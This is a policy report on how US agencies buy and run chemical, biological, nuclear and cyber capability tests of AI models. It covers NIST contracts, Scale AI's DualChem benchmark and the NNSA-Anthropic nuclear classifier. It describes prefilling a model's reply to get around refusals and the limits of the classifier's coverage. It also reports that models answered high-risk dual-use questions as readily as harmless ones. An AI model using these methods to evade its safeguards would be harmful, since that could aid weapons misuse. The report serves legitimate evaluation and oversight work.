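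The agreement suits a buyer that cannot predict what it will need, as contract tracker Federal Compass explains in its listing, *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*. But a supplier with no guaranteed income has little reason to keep chemists available for NIST, so they may be busy with an AI developer's project when an order arrives.

The agreement saves NIST from renegotiating the standard terms for each order, but NIST still cannot simply choose the supplier it prefers. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, has long required officials to seek competition for an order under a basic ordering agreement much as they would for a separate contract.

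NIST ran the original competition under simplified acquisition procedures. These let officials ask for quotations instead of full proposals and compare the quotations without a formal scoring plan or several rounds of negotiation. In 2025, agencies could ordinarily use these procedures for commercial services worth up to $7.5 million. NIST classed the tests as commercial, which is plausible because AI developers buy similar work.

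NIST used full and open competition under these procedures, so any qualified firm could send a quotation. The procedures mainly reduced scrutiny, because they let officials keep shorter records of the reasons for their decisions. In its award notice, NIST did not give the number of bidders or explain why these five won.

### What the $3 million means

NIST's award notice gives a single "Total Agreement Ceiling Value" of $3 million for all five agreements, but Federal Compass lists a $3 million ceiling for SecureBio's agreement alone. If each supplier had its own $3 million ceiling, NIST could order up to $15 million of work.

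The suppliers probably share a single $3 million ceiling. Signature Science described NIST as placing orders "under a $3M ceiling" and didn't suggest that the amount was for it alone. A contract database may also record the full shared amount against every supplier, which would explain the tracker's figure. Separate ceilings would total $15 million, twice the ordinary limit for the simplified procedures NIST used. A higher limit exists for some purchases, including certain work on defence against chemical or biological attack, but NIST didn't mention using it. The text of the agreements would settle the question, but NIST's notice doesn't include it.

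The agreement's ceiling is small for work of this kind. It averages $600,000 a year if the agreement runs the full five years. DSIT listed Imperial's laboratory uplift trial at about £210,000, so that yearly average would pay for perhaps two trials of that size and little else.

The ceiling only limits what NIST may order. When NIST places an order, it obligates money, or legally commits it, and pays the supplier later. In December 2025, Federal Compass listed one order to SecureBio, effective 17 October, with $331,800 obligated. That was 11% of the ceiling, and SecureBio may not yet have received all of the money. Mueller and Donoughe refer to a "US CAISI Bio R&D contract", presumably this order, but do not describe the work. It is unclear whether NIST has ordered anything from the other four suppliers.

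NIST has also committed much less than it may spend on its cyber tests. In September 2025 it ordered evaluation tasks from Analygence, a small company, for up to $2.1 million. HigherGov (2025), another contract tracker, listed $813,700 as obligated, less than half the maximum.

Agencies can also raise contract ceilings. G2Xchange's *Justification and Approval for Other than Full and Open Competition* (2026) covers an increase from $45 million to $67.5 million on a separate federal contract with Battelle for chemical work unrelated to AI. The agency published a justification for the increase.

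The first year of CAISI's agreements ended on 17 August 2026. NIST could extend them by one year at a time until August 2030. It is not clear whether NIST used the first extension. If NIST let the agreements lapse, CAISI would need to hold another competition or use one of the quicker routes described below to order more of this work.

### How long the purchase took

NIST posted the solicitation on 22 April 2025, with quotations due on 9 May. On 29 May it changed the statement of work and the instructions to bidders, and moved the deadline to 17 June.

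| Date | Step | Days from posting |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2024 | Responses to market research due | 160 before |
| 2 April 2025 | NIST announces the coming solicitation | 20 before |
| 22 April 2025 | NIST posts the solicitation | 0 |
| 9 May 2025 | Original deadline | 17 |
| 29 May 2025 | NIST changes the work and the deadline | 37 |
| 17 June 2025 | Final deadline | 56 |
| 14 August 2025 | NIST signs with five suppliers | 114 |
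| 17 October 2025 | SecureBio's order takes effect | 178 |

The new deadline added 39 days. Without the extension, NIST would have finished in 75 days, assuming evaluation took the same time. The extra time may have been worthwhile if the original statement of work was wrong, since a mistake there could have affected orders for five years.

The awards came 58 days after the final deadline, close to the 56-day median for AISI's call-offs. But AISI had a contract under way at the end of its wait, while CAISI still had to place an order. NIST warned bidders that it could not make any award until it had approvals under Executive Order 14222, which President Trump signed to cut spending through the Department of Government Efficiency. It is unclear how many of the 58 days those approvals took.

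The AI market moved much faster than the contracting process. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark results into one Capabilities Index. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the median time a model held first place on that index was seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would have changed twice between the solicitation and the awards, and three times before SecureBio's order took effect.

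The comparison matters most for tests of one particular model. If CAISI wanted an expert red team for an unreleased model, hiring a supplier 114 days later would be far too late. A delay in buying laboratory questions would matter less, because a good set can stay useful through several releases, at least until models answer nearly all of them correctly.

Later orders should be quicker because the suppliers have already accepted the general terms. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Talent 2.0 Basic Ordering Agreement (BOA) Ordering Guide* (2025), which the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) wrote for a similar agreement, divides an order into four steps: planning, preparing the requirements, requesting proposals and making the award. If NIST could complete these steps in three weeks, a supplier would have four weeks of a typical seven-week lead left to test a model. With a standing order for a set number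 of expert hours, CAISI could start within days. But it would be paying for time instead of a finished product, so it would have to supervise the work more closely. NIST's cyber order with Analygence uses this kind of labour-hour pricing.

There is little evidence so far that orders are quick. SecureBio's order took effect 64 days after NIST signed the agreements, which is longer than the median model stays in the lead. NIST may have spent some of that time deciding what to buy, so the figure doesn't show how fast it could place an urgent order.

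NIST has considered buying other tests in a similar way. In March 2025, it looked for suppliers to measure how well models write software and carry out AI research. It gave them ten days to respond and asked for data on how long the tasks take human experts. That September, NIST published its *Sources Sought Notice for Dataset Generation, Annotation, and Translation for AI systems* (2025) to find suppliers that could write, label and translate test material on subjects including chemistry, fraud and sycophancy. Individual orders would set the size, subject and quality standards of each dataset.

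The September plan would make checking harder, because NIST wanted suppliers that could provide all three services and translate between any two of 19 languages. CAISI is unlikely to have staff who can judge a chemistry question in Yoruba. NIST planned to require suppliers to report how often their translators agreed and how accurate they were. CAISI would still have reason to pay someone else to recheck a sample, because suppliers would be reporting on their own work.

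### Renting computers for open-weight models

CAISI also needs somewhere to run the models it tests. When a developer offers a model only through its own service, CAISI can connect to that service. But many models, including leading Chinese ones, are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. To test these, CAISI has to find suitable computers and set the models up correctly.

In *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026), dated 24 February, NIST sought companies that could host and run AI models for CAISI. They would have to make a new model available within a few business days of its release, and add capacity quickly without CAISI reserving it all in advance. They would also need a checklist to confirm that each model was running properly. A badly configured model may fail at tasks it could otherwise do, and CAISI might then mistake the supplier's error for a limit of the model.

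Suppliers could not keep "inference data", the material that passes through a model when someone uses it, which in a test includes the questions and the model's answers. A supplier's log of a biology test might contain instructions that help someone cause harm, and would also show which dangers the government was investigating. If test questions leaked from the log into the training data of a later model, CAISI could no longer tell whether that model had worked out the answers or memorised them.

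One drawback of deleting the data is that the supplier will have no copy to compare with CAISI's if someone later disputes a result, so CAISI must keep complete records. CAISI also needs a way to confirm that the supplier deletes the data. NIST could require an audit or technical controls, but it did not specify any such check in the notice.

Two weeks later, NIST revised the notice and asked for more control over the models. It wanted to send text to a model without the standard formatting that separates a user's message from the model's reply. Testers can then write the start of an answer themselves and see whether the model continues it, which sometimes gets around a refusal. NIST also asked for direct access to the graphics processors that run the models, which would let CAISI train a model further, an elicitation method that shallow tests leave out. The revision added security standards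 for sensitive government information and required all storage and processing to stay in the United States.

NIST planned to request quotations by the end of March 2026 and to sign a contract by the end of June. It is unclear whether NIST signed one. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April, so it had some way to run such models by then. It could have used its own computers, an existing contract or a newly hired supplier.

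### Other fast routes

Besides CRADAs, CAISI has several alternatives to a new competition. The simplest is to place an order under a contract that NIST already has. It bought the Analygence cyber tasks this way, through an existing contract for cybersecurity and privacy support. Only small businesses that already had places on that contract could compete, and two bid. NIST avoided a public competition but couldn't consider bids from specialist evaluators outside the group. An order must also fall within the contract's general subject, so officials can't lawfully use a cybersecurity contract to buy a virology study.

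NIST can also order through other agencies' contracts if the contract terms allow it. GSA runs many contracts for this purpose, and NIST asked companies interested in its dataset work whether they already held one. If NIST used a GSA contract, GSA would set the terms and the list of suppliers, which might not include the best biology testers.

Sole-source awards are the American equivalent of DSIT's direct awards. NIST can lawfully make them if only one supplier can reasonably do the work, and in some other cases, such as real urgency. It makes such awards in fields other than AI testing. In 2025, NIST announced that it would buy 200 devices for testing chip packaging from a New York research foundation, which it had identified as the only suitable supplier. In February 2026, NIST gave rival suppliers two weeks to come forward before making a sole-source award in its semiconductor programme.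 For larger purchases, officials generally must publish a written justification.

NIST could legitimately justify a sole-source award to an evaluator that owns a good unpublished test, because nobody else can sell that test. NIST would get the test quickly but would have no competing bid to compare the price with. It might also struggle to change suppliers later without losing the ability to compare new models with old ones.

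Agencies can also award some contracts directly to small businesses owned by socially and economically disadvantaged people, under the 8(a) programme. According to HigherGov, NIST used the programme to hire GBS Solutions for support work on its AI risk management framework. CAISI could lawfully use it for model tests too, but would have to find a qualifying firm with the right scientists and would give up the chance to compare several proposals.

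In an interagency order, one part of the government pays another to do the work. The Economy Act allows this when the other agency can do the job and a commercial supplier could not do it as cheaply or conveniently. NIST can use these orders, including for work by weapons scientists at national laboratories. Such an order avoids a public competition and keeps sensitive material inside secure facilities. But outsiders may see little of the price or the specification, and CAISI has to fit its deadline around the other agency's work.

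An other transaction agreement gives officials the most freedom. Most ordinary purchasing rules don't apply, so the two sides can negotiate their own terms on matters such as payment, data and intellectual property. The Pentagon often uses these agreements to develop prototypes with companies that avoid normal government contracts. An agency needs authority from Congress to sign them. Congress gave the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, that authority for semiconductor programmes, but it would not obviously cover tests of AI models. CAISI would probably need clearer authority from Congress before relying on this route. Even with that authority, a losing supplier would have fewer ways to challenge an award than under an ordinary contract, and the public might learn less about why the winner was chosen.

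## Scale AI's research agreement with the US centre

In February 2025, CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced a research agreement with Scale AI, a San Francisco company that mainly supplies training data to AI developers. Scale would receive no federal money, unlike the chemistry and biology suppliers in the previous section, which earn a fee for each order. The agreement produced its first published benchmark, a chemistry test called DualChem, in October 2026.

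### How a CRADA works

The agreement is a CRADA, a type of agreement Congress created in 1986 to let federal laboratories do research with companies, universities and other outsiders. Under the U.S. Code, the laboratory may contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, and the partner may contribute all of these as well as money. The *Contracting Cone*, a purchasing guide from the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University, lists testing and evaluation among the permitted uses of CRADAs.

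The law also states that a CRADA is not a procurement contract, which helps explain why the laboratory may not pay its partner. If payments were allowed, officials could hire a favoured company in the name of research and avoid the competition that purchasing law requires.

A partner can give money to the laboratory, which may use it to hire people for the joint work. These hires don't count towards the agency's staffing limits. This might appeal to CAISI, which is short of money, but a company with customers among the developers would then be paying the salaries of government testers. It is unclear whether Scale contributed any money.

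CAISI did not have to hold a competition. According to the 2008 version of NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)*, a CRADA starts with the NIST scientists who would do the work. If they favour it, one of them drafts a statement of work with the partner and then a memo seeking approval. The law requires laboratories to give small businesses special consideration and to prefer firms that will manufacture in the United States, but it doesn't require them to advertise or compare offers.

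Oversight of CRADAs is also lighter. The head of the parent agency can reject the agreement or demand changes within 30 days, and the agency must keep a record of every CRADA. Under many procurement contracts, officials can audit the supplier, which must follow federal cost-accounting rules. Many commercial companies dread such terms, according to Szeliga in *Alternative Agreements For Research And Development With NASA*, so a CRADA may attract partners who would never bid for a contract.

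The current version of NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009) lets each side own what its employees invent or create. The government normally gets a free, permanent licence to use the partner's inventions, and the partner gets the first option on a licence to NIST's. These rules suit patentable inventions, such as a new sensor, better than they suit exam questions. If Scale's employees wrote the DualChem questions, Scale probably owns them. CAISI's right to edit them or pass them to another supplier would then depend on its agreement with Scale.

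NIST is not allowed to disclose a partner's trade secrets. It can also protect commercially sensitive results of the joint work for up to five years and exempt them from the Freedom of Information Act. NIST said in its guidance for partners that it prefers to publish. It may hold results back for up to a year if its lead scientist agrees, and for up to five years only in extraordinary cases.

### Twenty months to a first benchmark

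At first, Scale AI presented the agreement mainly as a testing service. A developer of any size could have its model tested once, using methods Scale had developed with the government, and then choose whether to share the results with the institute and its counterparts abroad. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own costly testing facilities. The tests might cover mathematics, reasoning and coding, and Scale promised more details "in the coming weeks". According to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* (2025), Scale was the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on the institute's behalf.

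In October 2026, Scale published a different benchmark, a chemistry test meant to help government agencies judge risk. It is unclear whether any developer used the voluntary testing service. Scale did pursue its plan to work with institutes abroad, and announced a memorandum of understanding with South Korea's AI Safety Institute in October 2025 (Scale AI (2025)).

DualChem appeared 625 days after the agreement was announced. That is more than five times the 114 days CAISI took to run the competition for its ordering agreement. The comparison is a little unfair to Scale, because the competition ended at signing, before anyone had written a test. But the 625 days also exclude the early talks. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the idea came from the company's dealings with the institute when the government first set it up.

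Research agreements can be quick to sign, which is why people often recommend them, but they do not speed up the work that follows. An unpaid partner may also be tempted to put paying customers first. The government may have caused some of the delay too. It reorganised the institute four months into the agreement and, according to Fenkell, chose chemistry, a subject Scale had not mentioned in its announcement. Scale may also have shared early versions with CAISI long before it published anything.

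### What DualChem measures

According to Scale, earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests. A legitimate chemist might realistically ask DualChem's questions, but the answers could also help someone cause harm. Sehwag (2026) explained in *Introducing DualChem* that Scale wanted to find out whether a model would give the same answer in support of either purpose. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave FedScoop the example of protein synthesis, where the same process could produce a good or a bad material.

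The test has 600 questions on subjects including molecular design, synthesis procedures and information management. Experts curated the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. CAISI and other government specialists advised on the scope and helped with the taxonomy, which sorts the questions into types. Experts also judged how serious the questions' dual-use risk was.

Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, luck would rarely move a score by more than four percentage points, so the best models really are better than the typical one.

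It is harder to tell whether 50% is a high score, because Scale did not tell FedScoop what random guessing or a human chemist would score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists accuracies from 58.6% to 78.2% on the chemistry part of WMDP, an older test of hazardous knowledge. The chemistry part has 408 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so random guessing would score about 25%. If DualChem's questions are open-ended, 50% on it could be more impressive than 60% on WMDP.

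Scale also studied how models assess risk. The models' assessments often differed from the experts', and models usually answered even the questions they classified as dual-use. This isn't necessarily a fault, because dual-use questions have legitimate uses by definition, and a model that refused them all would be of little use to working chemists.

More worryingly, the balance of risk and benefit did not affect how often the models answered. Suppose experts pick 100 questions with high benefit and low risk, and 100 with the reverse. A careful model might answer 95 of the first group and 20 of the second. A model that answers 85 of each may be able to identify the risk, but the risk doesn't change how often it answers. Sehwag told FedScoop that her team had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find this.

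*CyberDualEval* (2026) reports a similar finding for cybersecurity, based on 1,290 tasks that range from analysing a software weakness to writing a working attack. It scored answers by how much they reduced an attacker's remaining effort, which is closer to what a government wants to know than whether the answers were correct.

CAISI may find the refusal results less useful than the accuracy scores, because tests of a model supplied with weakened safeguards show little about how often the public version will refuse.

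### Accuracy and uplift

Sehwag told FedScoop that her team wanted to learn how much uplift a novice could get from a model. The scores Scale reported are only indirect evidence of this, because they come from models working alone. A model that cannot answer a question is unlikely to help a novice with it, so a low score is somewhat reassuring. But a correct answer gives the novice little uplift if they could have found it with a search engine. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that tests should measure how much risk a model adds beyond that posed by the tools a person already has.

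A model's own score can also overstate what a novice would achieve with it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published on Scale's research site, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. Participants did the tasks on computers, and the most complex took up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the models alone often did better than the novices using them. CAISI would need a similar study in chemistry before it could turn DualChem scores into an estimate of uplift, and even that study would leave out laboratory work.

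Scores on single questions are also a poor guide to success at a long procedure. If a synthesis has five steps and a model gets each one right half the time, a novice who follows it blindly will succeed about 3% of the time. At 67% per step, the novice will succeed about 14% of the time. The 17-point gap between DualChem's typical and best scores could therefore mean a fourfold difference in the success rate. A novice who can check each step and ask again would succeed much more often, while a trained chemist may need help with only one step.

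### Who controls the test

In 2025, Scale planned for the government to create benchmarks and for independent organisations to run the tests. For DualChem, Scale did most of the work on both the benchmark and the tests, and it also published the results.

Fenkell told FedScoop that the government "has to be the one to make the analysis" and then the policy decisions. This is a sensible division of labour, but Scale had already published its own analysis, including the conclusion that models fail to weigh risk against benefit. To reach an independent view, CAISI would need the questions, the models' full answers and chemists who could re-mark a sample.

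Fenkell also said that the test data is "held out", meaning that Scale keeps it away from models so that they can't learn the answers in training. This secrecy stops outside chemists from checking the questions, and it may be hard to maintain. If Scale reached some of the 30 or so models through their developers' ordinary services, those developers may now have copies of the questions. AISI's cyber-range contracts guarded against this by barring models that keep logs. It is unclear whether Scale negotiated terms that prevented developers from storing the questions.

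### Scale's customers and Meta's stake

Scale has commercial reasons to care about the results. It sells training data, and could learn what data developers will want next from the chemistry questions that models get wrong. It also sells testing to the government, and in 2024 the Pentagon gave it a one-year contract to work out how to test large language models. Fenkell hopes DualChem will be a "blueprint" for further collaboration, and said Scale could easily build similar tests in any other domain that agencies care about, so the unpaid work could lead to paid contracts. There is no evidence that these commercial interests affected DualChem's questions or scores.

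A larger potential conflict arose four months after Scale announced the agreement. In June 2025, Meta, which develops frontier models, bought a reported 49% stake in Scale for about $14.3 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta. CAISI's partner might now test models from Meta and its competitors while Meta owned almost half of it. Meta's shares carry no votes, but Scale still has a reason to avoid embarrassing such a large investor.

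It is unclear whether Scale's research paper on DualChem discloses Meta's stake in the company, or whether Meta's models were among those tested. Anyone comparing the models' scores would want to know both. FedScoop's article on the results described Scale as a company that builds testing infrastructure for the public and private sectors, with no mention of Meta in that description. Sehwag credited CAISI and government experts with helping to shape the test, but did not mention Meta in that passage either.

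The general rules for CRADAs do little about this kind of conflict. NIST requires CRADAs not to create conflicts of interest for the agency or its research staff. The law requires agencies to review their standards of conduct for cases such as an employee negotiating an agreement with a former employer. Neither rule covers a domestic shareholder in the partner, though the law directs laboratories to consider foreign control. CAISI could make disclosure a condition of any future agreement with Scale.

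### The OpenMined agreement

CAISI's CRADA with the nonprofit OpenMined, announced on 27 March 2026, is for research on confidential testing methods. OpenMined makes open-source software for analysing data across organisations without handing it over. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), the methods should also work when the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. The partners plan to use OpenMined's PySyft, which lets researchers analyse private data without seeing or copying it, as described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. The researcher typically sends analysis code to the organisation that holds the data, and the organisation runs the code and returns only the results.

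Such methods might eventually help with DualChem's secrecy problem. Scale wants to keep its questions from developers, and developers want to keep their models from outsiders. If software could let CAISI run the test without either side seeing the other's material, both could keep their secrets. CAISI would still need a way to confirm that the developer had supplied the right model, and if the answers were hidden too, nobody could check the marking.

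OpenMined has less opportunity than Scale to favour a particular developer, because the announced work is on methods and does not involve ranking models. It has an interest in the government adopting its software, but the code is open-source, so CAISI could probably keep using it if the partnership ended. NIST gave workforce and productivity effects as examples of what the research might help measure, so CAISI may not use the methods for weapons-related tests soon.

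## National laboratories as testers of weapons knowledge

A government can't simply hire a testing company to find out whether an AI model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, because most of the people who would recognise a correct answer work in weapons laboratories and much of what they know is secret. In the United States, these laboratories belong to the Department of Energy (DOE), and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency inside DOE, oversees the weapons work.

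American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Anyone who writes or grades a test on the subject therefore needs a security clearance and must work on approved computers in approved buildings. The grades can also be secret, because they can reveal which of a model's answers are correct. For example, a tester might ask a model for ten solutions to a design problem, and the developer's logs would keep all ten. If the tester then told the developer that only the seventh would work, the developer would have learned a weapons secret without seeing a classified document.

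In chemistry and biology, by contrast, much of the relevant knowledge is in textbooks and journals. Commercial suppliers, such as those in CAISI's ordering agreement, can test models on that published knowledge. The government needs its own laboratories when a test depends on secret information, such as intelligence about what a particular group is trying to make or defence research on a particular chemical or biological agent.

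Commercial models seem to have gaps in specialised nuclear knowledge. The three nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, have built a prototype model trained on data that each keeps to itself. Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the project at Sandia, said in Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* that commercial models often fall short on questions relevant to the NNSA's mission, partly because they lack this data. This is only mildly reassuring, because he was describing how useful the models are to weapons scientists, and a model that is inadequate for them could still teach a great deal to someone with no training.

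### How a classified test works

Under the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with the Commerce Department, Commerce negotiates access to models with developers on behalf of both departments. DOE then leads the nuclear and radiological tests, both classified and unclassified, and also carries out chemical and biological tests. Commerce leads unclassified tests across a wider range of dangers. A developer may therefore deal mainly with Commerce's CAISI even though DOE's scientists do the nuclear testing.

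The testers then need somewhere to run the model, because a classified question typed into a developer's ordinary service would end up on a computer that isn't approved to hold it. One option is to ask only unclassified questions and keep the grading secret, but then the testers have to avoid asking directly about the most sensitive points. The other is to run the model inside a secure government system, which allows more direct questions but requires the developer to trust the government with a copy of its most valuable product. CAISI's 2026 agreements allow for testing inside such systems.

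Weapons scientists then question the model, follow up on promising answers and judge how far it got. Finally, a reviewer who knows the classification rules decides what may leave the secure facility. The developer could receive the result in several forms.

| What the developer receives | What it can do | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| An overall verdict | Decide whether to release the model or add safeguards | How hard the testers tried and where they drew the line |
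| A list of warning signs, written so that people without clearances may read it | Build a filter for dangerous conversations | Any warning sign that was too sensitive to list |
| Labels on example prompts, marking each as harmful or harmless | Measure how well the filter works | Whether real misuse resembles the examples |
| A briefing for employees who have clearances | Ask about methods and particular failures | The details, for any engineer without a clearance |

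CAISI can face the same limits as a developer. Under the memorandum, DOE may brief Commerce staff on classified conclusions if they have clearances and a need to know. To regrade a sample of nuclear answers, CAISI would need a cleared weapons specialist and permission to see the answers. Without both, it has to rely on DOE's grading.

### Who runs the laboratories and who pays

DOE has seventeen national laboratories. At all but one, the government owns the site and a contractor employs the staff and manages the work. Triad National Security, a company formed by Battelle, the University of California and Texas A&M University, runs Los Alamos. Battelle is also one of the five suppliers under CAISI's chemistry and biology agreement, so CAISI could deal with Battelle both as a commercial supplier and as a part-manager of a laboratory.

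These contractor-run laboratories are federally funded research and development centers, or FFRDCs. The government created this category to get long-term access to scientists it would struggle to hire as civil servants. An FFRDC may see sensitive government plans that an ordinary contractor would not. In return, it must act in the public interest, disclose its affairs to its sponsoring agency and generally avoid competing with private companies. It can work for others only within limits its sponsor sets.

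An agency outside DOE usually pays for a laboratory's help through DOE. The agency and the laboratory first agree on the task and estimate its cost. DOE checks that the task suits the laboratory, leaves room for DOE's own work and doesn't compete unfairly with private firms. The agency then sends the money to DOE, which adds the task to the laboratory operator's contract. DOE normally recovers the full cost, including a share of what the secure buildings and equipment cost. If the results are late, the agency has to complain to DOE, because it has no contract with the laboratory.

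Under the 2024 memorandum, each department covers its own costs, neither has a binding obligation, and either can leave with 30 days' notice. Not having to pay for tests suits CAISI's small budget, but CAISI can't insist on a test if the laboratories are busy. The memorandum was due to last five years, until August 2029. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden order that prompted it, but the memorandum rests on the departments' ordinary legal powers, so the revocation would not by itself have ended it.

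Britain's weapons laboratories are closer to central government. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which studies chemical and biological defence at Porton Down, is part of the Ministry of Defence. The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which designs and builds Britain's nuclear warheads, is a company that the ministry has owned outright since 2021. When the government renamed AISI in February 2025, it said the institute would work with Dstl to assess the risks of frontier AI, but it gave no test designs or results. AWE would be the natural place to grade nuclear questions, though its role in AISI's work is unclear. AISI can probably use either body without a public competition, but it would face the same problem of checking secret work.

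### The TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI coordinates much of this work through a taskforce it chairs, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which began in November 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members came from four departments. The Defense Department's representatives included its AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA), and DOE brought ten national laboratories. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) represented Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health represented the health department.

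By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. Members use their own experts and equipment to develop test methods and assess risks together, and to take part in red-teaming exercises. Their subjects include nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber threats, critical infrastructure, and conventional military capabilities. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is one of the ten laboratories (PNNL, 2024).

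The taskforce gives CAISI a way to find the right specialist without a new agreement for every question. If a model gives a worrying answer about radioactive material, CAISI can ask DOE to have a weapons scientist review the answer. Evaluators from other agencies can also join CAISI's tests and regularly comment on them, according to NIST. But CAISI depends on staff who answer to other departments, and a laboratory may not be able to spare scientists for a two-week model test when they have urgent weapons work.

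### The NNSA's work with Anthropic

The best-documented nuclear case began in April 2024, when Anthropic and the NNSA agreed to assess Anthropic's Claude models. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information from the models in a secure environment. The partners then built a classifier, software that sorts worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones.

Because the NNSA could not share everything it knew about weapons and Anthropic would not share its users' conversations, the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. It used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA. NNSA staff checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, and Anthropic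 made changes and repeated the process.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were worrying. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the total at more than 300, so probably around 80 were harmless. With so few harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be 3% or 4%.

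That matters because almost everyone who talks to a chatbot about nuclear subjects has a harmless reason. Suppose ten out of 100,000 such conversations come from people seeking help with a weapon. The classifier would catch nine or ten of them. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and only about one in a hundred flagged conversations would be dangerous.

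After Anthropic began running the classifier on a share of real conversations, the classifier wrongly flagged some that were only about news from the Middle East. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running. This was a better test than the artificial prompts in one respect, because the red team was not trying to match the NNSA's examples.

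The 96% figure measures how well a filter applies the NNSA's warning signs to prompts derived from the NNSA's examples, not Claude's safety. A dangerous approach missing from both the warning signs and the examples would not have lowered the score. Anthropic's account also leaves out what the NNSA learned about Claude's own nuclear knowledge, which an institute would most want to know before the model's release.

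Still, Anthropic got a working safeguard from experts it could not have hired, and the NNSA did not have to publish its secrets for the safeguard to be used. Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A developer could use the same method for chemical or biological secrets if the relevant agency can describe the warning signs without revealing too much.

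### Los Alamos and laboratory biology

Los Alamos National Laboratory has worked with OpenAI on a different question, whether a model helps people carry out hands-on biology experiments. Earlier studies had mostly tested written answers, but a person can know a procedure and still fail to carry it out in the lab. In 2024, Los Alamos planned to have experts perform and troubleshoot a safe set of standard laboratory tasks with help from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model. The model could respond to images and speech as well as text, so a participant might show it a failed experiment instead of describing it. Los Alamos expected to measure how much more of the work people completed with the model's help, and how accurately they did it.

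OpenAI said Los Alamos's new AI Risks Technical Assessment Group would lead the laboratory's side of the work. Los Alamos later described a year of research with the company.

A Los Alamos pilot study from December 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, used the same method and may have come out of that partnership. Its participants were laboratory employees who had never done hands-on biology. One group had an AI reasoning model and the other had only the internet. Both groups had to put a supplied piece of DNA into *E. coli* and get the bacteria to produce a small marker molecule. Mass spectrometry showed whether they had succeeded.

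This design can catch errors that a written test would miss, such as contaminated samples or a misused instrument. The internet is also the right baseline, since anyone can use a search engine. But people who work at a national laboratory, even in other jobs, may be more comfortable with technical instructions than most novices. The task was also much easier than making a dangerous pathogen.

A pilot mainly shows whether a larger study would work. Suppose the pilot had five people in each group, and four succeeded with the model while two did without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. The pilot's report also says such studies can take months to plan and run.

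This experiment required no classified knowledge, and a university or a commercial laboratory could have run it. AISI hired Imperial College's company for a similar trial. Los Alamos would have a clearer advantage if the experiment used controlled materials, or if the choice of task depended on secret intelligence.

### Testers who are also customers

Because of the limits on their outside work, FFRDCs get little of their income from the companies they test. But the laboratories also use those companies' products. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that about 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would get access to its latest models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. OpenAI and Microsoft would install a model on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for scientists at all three weapons laboratories. Some of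 the work would concern nuclear security, and OpenAI employees with clearances would advise on it.

The NNSA's relationship with Anthropic also had two purposes. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that, over the same period, the partners were looking for ways to use Claude safely in top secret settings.

Scientists who use a model every day get better at testing it because they learn how to phrase questions and when to try again, which makes shallow elicitation less likely. Developer employees with security clearances can also help fix problems that they could not be told about without clearance.

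If a laboratory's scientists rely on a company's model, its managers may hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses the company or delays its next release. A federal laboratory may also accept a partner's funds under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). There is no evidence that such ties changed a result at Los Alamos or the NNSA. Still, they make a laboratory only partly independent of developers, so readers of a test result should be able to see what other work the tester does with the company. A laboratory could also separate the people who test a model from those who negotiate its use.

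The NSA has a similar double role in cyber tests. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that the agency wanted "access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The NSA was already using versions of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, to test American military networks and to look for weaknesses in rival states' networks. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration over export controls. An agency that needs a model for its own operations has good reason to learn what the model can do, but also to stay on good terms with the company that makes it.

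### Executive Order 14409

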